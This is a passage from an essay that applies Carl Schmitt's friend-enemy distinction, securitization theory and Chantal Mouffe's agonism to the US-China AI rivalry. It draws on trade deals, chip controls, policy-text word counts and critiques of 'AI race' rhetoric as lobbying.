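Trade can also be a weapon, as Schmitt said of embargoes and credit. In the November 2025 trade deal, China agreed to end its retaliation against American chipmakers and effectively eliminate its export controls on rare earths, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, suggests using similar trade pressure to get an agreement to slow AI. He thinks China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal.

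Talks between the US and China do not refute the friend–enemy reading either. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 because they had come close to nuclear war. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In Shenzhen, by Bessent's account, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Two states that could never fight would have little reason to promise each other that a human will take part in launching any major military operation.

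If the two are enemies, their conduct in the talks resembles the limited, lawful enmity that Schmitt admired in his later work more than a war against a monster, because each government treats the other as an equal whose promises are worth having. But the talks have not made either side relax. Hass (2026), in *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump*, observes that Trump's administration has taken competitive measures alongside his conciliatory gestures, and that Beijing has not let its guard down. A settlement over Taiwan, or two armed forces that had stopped planning to fight each other, would be better evidence against enmity.

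### Enemies, competitors or both

In *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, Schmid, Lambach and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question without using Schmitt. They compared China, the United States and the European Union to see whether their AI development looks more like an arms race or a race to innovate. Two of them, Diehl and Lambach, had already traced the arms-race story and the three powers' strategies in a 2022 essay, *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, and concluded that this was clearly a competition but not a classic arms race.

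The 2025 study takes a position somewhere in between. Governments present AI as a key to national prosperity and present innovation as a contribution to national security. They combine economic and security interests with a wish for status, and they rarely use the opportunities they have to cooperate across borders. *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, 2025), a German summary, proposes calling this a "geopolitical innovation race".

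The finding is evidence against the view that the race is only about security. The two countries could still be enemies, because a quarrel over markets can also become intense enough to meet Schmitt's criterion. The wish for status is harder to fit into his scheme. A country that wants the best AI for prestige is behaving like a competitor, since it can get what it wants without threatening anyone's way of life.

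The case for enmity rests on the American government's efforts, under presidents of both parties, to slow China's progress as well as advance its own. Anthropic argued in 2026 that America's task is largely "to decide not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". These efforts reflect a belief that AI will decide which country is stronger, and that the stronger country may have to defend Taiwan, if it is the United States, or be able to take it, if it is China. If that belief is right, denying chips to China is preparation for a possible war, and would remain so even after a friendly summit.

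The opposing case is that people are using the language of war for an ordinary economic contest. Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) points out that AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology, useful across the whole economy, and that such technologies drive growth. One country's electricity did not make another's useless. Leads also tend to be short. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, which makes "winning" hard to define. The American government has also sold China good chips, and American companies have built products on Chinese models, which on this view they would not have done if they really thought of China as an enemy.

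Most of the AI race is better described as competition than as enmity. Competition explains the chip controls less well, because a government that feared only lost sales would not forbid its own companies to sell. The controls make sense if the US government thinks war is possible and wants to be stronger if it comes. That is a reason to call China a potential enemy, which is a weaker claim than the one in Wang's advertisement.

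One could instead answer the question separately for each kind of product. On this view, the two countries are potential enemies in weapons and competitors in consumer products, with chips somewhere in between because the same chip can train a shopping assistant or help guide a drone. The United States does roughly this by licensing the H200, holding back better chips and cutting tariffs on goods that neither side considers sensitive. Bauschard suggests a sensible place to draw the line. A Chinese lead matters strategically if it changes what one side can do to the other, for example, if China could use AI to attack American weapons and infrastructure and American systems could not detect the attack or recover from it.

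But this is a guide to trade policy, and Schmitt's question is about peoples. If the United States and China went to war, each would regard the other's makers of shopping assistants as part of the enemy, along with its makers of drones. General-purpose AI products are also hard to sort. Airbnb finds the Chinese model cheap and useful, while the two House chairs consider the same model a security risk, and both may be right.

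## Does enemy language describe the rivalry or drive it?

Calling China a potential enemy may describe an existing danger or help create one. Leo Strauss raised a similar doubt about Schmitt in 1932. In notes reprinted in the English edition of Schmitt's book, he argued that Schmitt claimed only to describe the political but wanted to preserve it.

### Strauss's doubt

Strauss starts from Schmitt's claim that people cannot escape the political. The claim rests on the view that human beings are dangerous, which Schmitt treats as a supposition, almost an article of faith (p. 58). Schmitt also admits that he does not know whether a world without politics will ever come about (pp. 53–54). Strauss infers that the political could disappear. Someone merely describing the political could accept that calmly, but Schmitt writes as though its loss would be a disaster.

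Strauss draws his evidence from Schmitt's wording. Schmitt allows that a world without war might have interesting competitions and intrigues (p. 35), and he puts entertainment last in a list of what would remain without politics (p. 53). Strauss reads this as contempt, and thinks Schmitt feared that people with nothing left to die for would live only to amuse themselves. A nation under threat has no reason to wish for dangerous enemies, so Strauss concludes that Schmitt's attachment to danger is moral, and that he values danger for the seriousness it gives to life.

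Schmitt could reply that his definition "neither favors war nor militarism, neither imperialism nor pacifism" (p. 33), and that it does not depend on whether a world without politics would be desirable (p. 35). These passages answer a charge of warmongering, which Strauss does not make, but they do not show that Schmitt would have been content to see the possibility of war disappear. Strauss relies heavily on tone, but Schmitt's distaste for a pacified world is hard to explain if he had no preference. The definition may still be accurate, since people can correctly describe something they are glad to find.

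Schmitt also knew that a description could be used against an opponent. In his day Germans were arguing over whether to call their payments to France "tribute" or "reparations". He thought "reparations" sounded more legal but was the more political word, because it also condemned the defeated side morally (pp. 31–32). "AI race" likewise sounds like a plain description, but anyone who accepts the phrase also accepts its assumption that a country can lose.

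### How an issue becomes a threat

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed a theory of how such words work, through a process they called securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) summarise its steps in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. A speaker with some authority says that something urgently threatens the survival of a thing people value, usually their state. If an audience accepts this, the government can take exceptional measures, such as acting in secret or setting aside its usual rules. A persuasive speaker can win this acceptance even if the threat is not real.

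Securitization depends on the audience believing that the threat is real. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) gives the example of Americans who describe Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. European companies that have had good experiences with Chinese technology may not believe them, in which case securitization fails.

The international relations scholar Michael C. Williams argued in *Words, Images, Enemies* (2003) that securitization theory owes much to Schmitt. Schmitt held that any subject can become political if the conflict over it grows intense enough, and Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde similarly hold that any subject can become a security issue if people accept that survival is at stake. In both accounts, the threat also justifies a decision to suspend the ordinary rules.

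Securitization theory differs from Schmitt on who can challenge that decision. Schmitt leaves it to the state, whereas the theory requires a speaker to persuade an audience that can refuse or later change its mind. Williams saw this need to give reasons as the theory's main protection against Schmitt's conclusions. Wæver uses the word "desecuritization" for moving an issue back into ordinary politics. Schmitt agreed that enemies need not be permanent, but he did not think a people could get rid of them by declaring its friendship for the whole world.

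### What the policy texts show

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the theory to 25 American "speech acts", meaning official documents, public statements and news articles. They chose texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, CNN and *The New York Times*. They tagged passages with 30 codes and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. This let them separate texts that name an adversary and demand urgent action from texts that treat AI as a risk to manage through rules.

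Enemy language was common but did not dominate. The researchers applied the code "risk" 1,135 times and "adversary" 255 times. The emphasis varied with who was writing. In 2019 the interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, referred to China 696 times. Militarization made up 10.67 percent of its codes and regulation 3.34 percent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization made up 1.60 percent and regulation 20.32 percent. Most of the scientific statements were about protecting humanity, not one nation. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, was an exception and presented China as a threat to the "free world".

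Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the language of risk because they think it leaves more room for international agreements. They add that a policy aimed at a rival can still protect everyone. If Washington made AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft, the models would also be harder for terrorists to steal.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official AI policy texts issued by the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025. They measured how often words occurred within 15 words of each other. On their scale, 0 means two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they never appear apart. The word most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts (0.517) and "robustness" in the American ones (0.383). In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and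 security, was most strongly associated with "stability" (0.242).

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. They say the EU regulates AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that the state must keep stable. They infer that the powers are not competing over a single asset. This inference goes too far, because two governments can regulate chatbots differently and both still want the best AI for their armed forces. The American texts they study also include Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked on the first day of his second term.

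Neither study can settle whether enemy language causes rivalry. Counting words shows that a security commission wrote about China far more than the White House did. It does not show whether the commission changed policy, or whether Congress wanted such a commission because it already feared China. To find out, researchers would need records of how officials reached their decisions, or cases in which the language changed while the military situation stayed the same. Neither study cites Carl Schmitt, either. (The Schmitt in Guo and Zhang's references is a recent writer on AI governance.)

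### Can talk of a race start one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, thinks enemy language can drive the rivalry. In a 2026 book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he argues that "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes this passage and takes up his argument. This line of criticism is older than the current AI boom. In 2019, *Killer Apps*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that the story of an AI arms race was itself creating new risks.

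The argument assumes that China is not racing to superintelligence. Transformer reports that China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI) and concentrates on getting AI into industry. The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. But in 2017 China set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing a race date from that plan. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026) finds that policymakers in both countries increasingly describe AI as a strategic rivalry. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is therefore more convincing about superintelligence than about AI in general.

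The next premise is that race talk breeds secrecy and distrust, and there is some direct evidence for the distrust. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation at a 2026 panel with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, whose opening line describes a race for "global dominance", came out during an AI conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant at the conference said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

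The argument's next premise, and its weakest, is that China would respond by racing. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* points out that Beijing can also hear what lobbyists tell Washington. If Chinese leaders came to believe that whoever fell behind would stay behind, they would have good reason to race, and Americans would take this as proof that they had been right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says only that China "may feel compelled" to race. The remark in Shanghai shows that American language makes life harder for Chinese safety advocates, but not that it changes the Chinese government's plans.

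The link is better documented in American policy. Transformer traces the chip controls of October 2022 partly to a 2021 report by the same National Security Commission, and partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" since then, in which American controls and Chinese retaliation lead to harsher measures. It warns that a cornered China may look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. China is responding here to the controls rather than to American rhetoric, but the language of a race helped persuade Americans to impose them.

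### Who gains from the story

Many of the people who talk about a race stand to profit from it. According to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission to the government mentioned China more than 30 times, in part to argue for relaxing copyright restrictions on training data.

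Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *The A.I. Cold War* that the supposed arms race also helps companies avoid scrutiny of their military products. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay. The fund was worth $45 billion by the time it collapsed, according to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity*.

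Citing the political scientist Jack Snyder, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison fits AI companies well because officials depend on them to explain what the technology can do. Neither this paper nor Transformer mentions Schmitt, but Cesarale and Pasquinelli, who make a similar charge against Thiel, do.

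A speaker's financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. The companies also disagree about chip controls. Anthropic asks for tighter controls to beat China, while Nvidia calls the controls misguided and says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Since both companies argue that their policy would help America win, that argument cannot by itself explain which policy the government adopts.

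The critics' evidence also overlaps. Transformer based much of its article on a paper that the article's writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the same paper. Transformer also discloses that its main funder paid for work at two of the think tanks in the story. The three works should therefore not count as independent confirmation of one another, but none of this discredits the lobbying record, much of which is public statements.

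### A rivalry without the rhetoric

If every executive and official stopped talking about a race, the two countries would still disagree about Taiwan and about how to organise the world. National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that their goals for world order are "fundamentally at odds", and that AI is a means of gaining the power to shape that order. On this view, the political conflict produces the technological race, and the language follows from both. Whatever language people used, AI would also remain useful for cyberattacks, guiding drones and perhaps finding submarines.

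A security dilemma, in which one state's defences make another less safe, can arise even if neither state sees the other as an enemy or speaks of it with hostility. Suppose the United States builds an AI system to track Chinese submarines, purely to protect its own ships. China relies on some of those submarines to deter a nuclear attack and cannot be sure that the United States would use the system only for defence, so it builds more missiles. The United States responds by improving its tracking.

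AI makes the problem worse because a government can photograph a rival's airfields but has no comparable way to measure its models. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the uncertain period before anyone reaches AGI. That uncertainty would be dangerous even between governments that never mentioned a race. Ferguson (2026) describes a "barely controlled" race between the two superpowers, restrained only by money and physical limits. If he is right, less hostile language would change little.

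Ignoring a real rival is dangerous too, as the leaders of the Weimar Republic found. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) describes the Chinese Communist Party as a real threat, but asks policymakers to examine each new claim of a race dispassionately. That advice applies to hawks as well as critics. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* reports that people who favour racing commonly say China would race whatever the United States did. This prediction about Chinese leaders needs evidence as much as the opposite prediction does.

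The security dilemma is a good argument against the view that words alone created the rivalry. Enemy language probably did not start it, but does make it harder to contain. How China reacts to the tracking system depends on what it thinks the Americans intend, and a Chinese planner who has read that Washington wants "global dominance" has more reason to assume the worst. Friendlier language alone is unlikely to undo that suspicion, given that Trump's warm words for Xi came alongside tighter chip controls.

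### Adversaries instead of enemies

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe agrees with Schmitt that conflict is a permanent part of politics and that liberals are wrong to expect discussion to dissolve it. But she thinks democratic institutions can turn enemies, who try to destroy each other, into adversaries, who try to defeat each other but accept the other side's right to exist and to fight for its ideas. She calls conflict between adversaries "agonism", and developed the idea in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) and *On the Political* (2005).

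Mouffe's model is designed for life inside a democracy, where adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality, though they disagree about what these require, and share elections that determine who wins. The United States and China have no common constitution and no such shared commitment. In *On the Political*, Mouffe argues for several regional powers in place of a single liberal order, without proposing a common constitution or commitment for the world. She takes the idea of regional powers partly from Schmitt's later work.

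States that are adversaries would therefore have to manage with less. They would need to recognise each other's right to exist, keep some rules even when breaking them would be useful, and have ways to check that the other side does the same. The United States and China already have a little of this in their AI dialogue and their channel for reporting incidents. Schmitt would object that two states which might still go to war remain enemies, whatever they call each other. Mouffe could accept that danger and still say that the rules make war less likely.

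A bigger difficulty is that many Americans who talk about a race to superintelligence expect the winner to dominate permanently. The loser of an election can accept defeat because there will be another one. Two countries can compete in the same spirit over chip sales or the best model of the year, since this year's loser may lead next year. But if each government believed that the race to superintelligence would have a permanent winner, neither could safely treat the other as a mere adversary.
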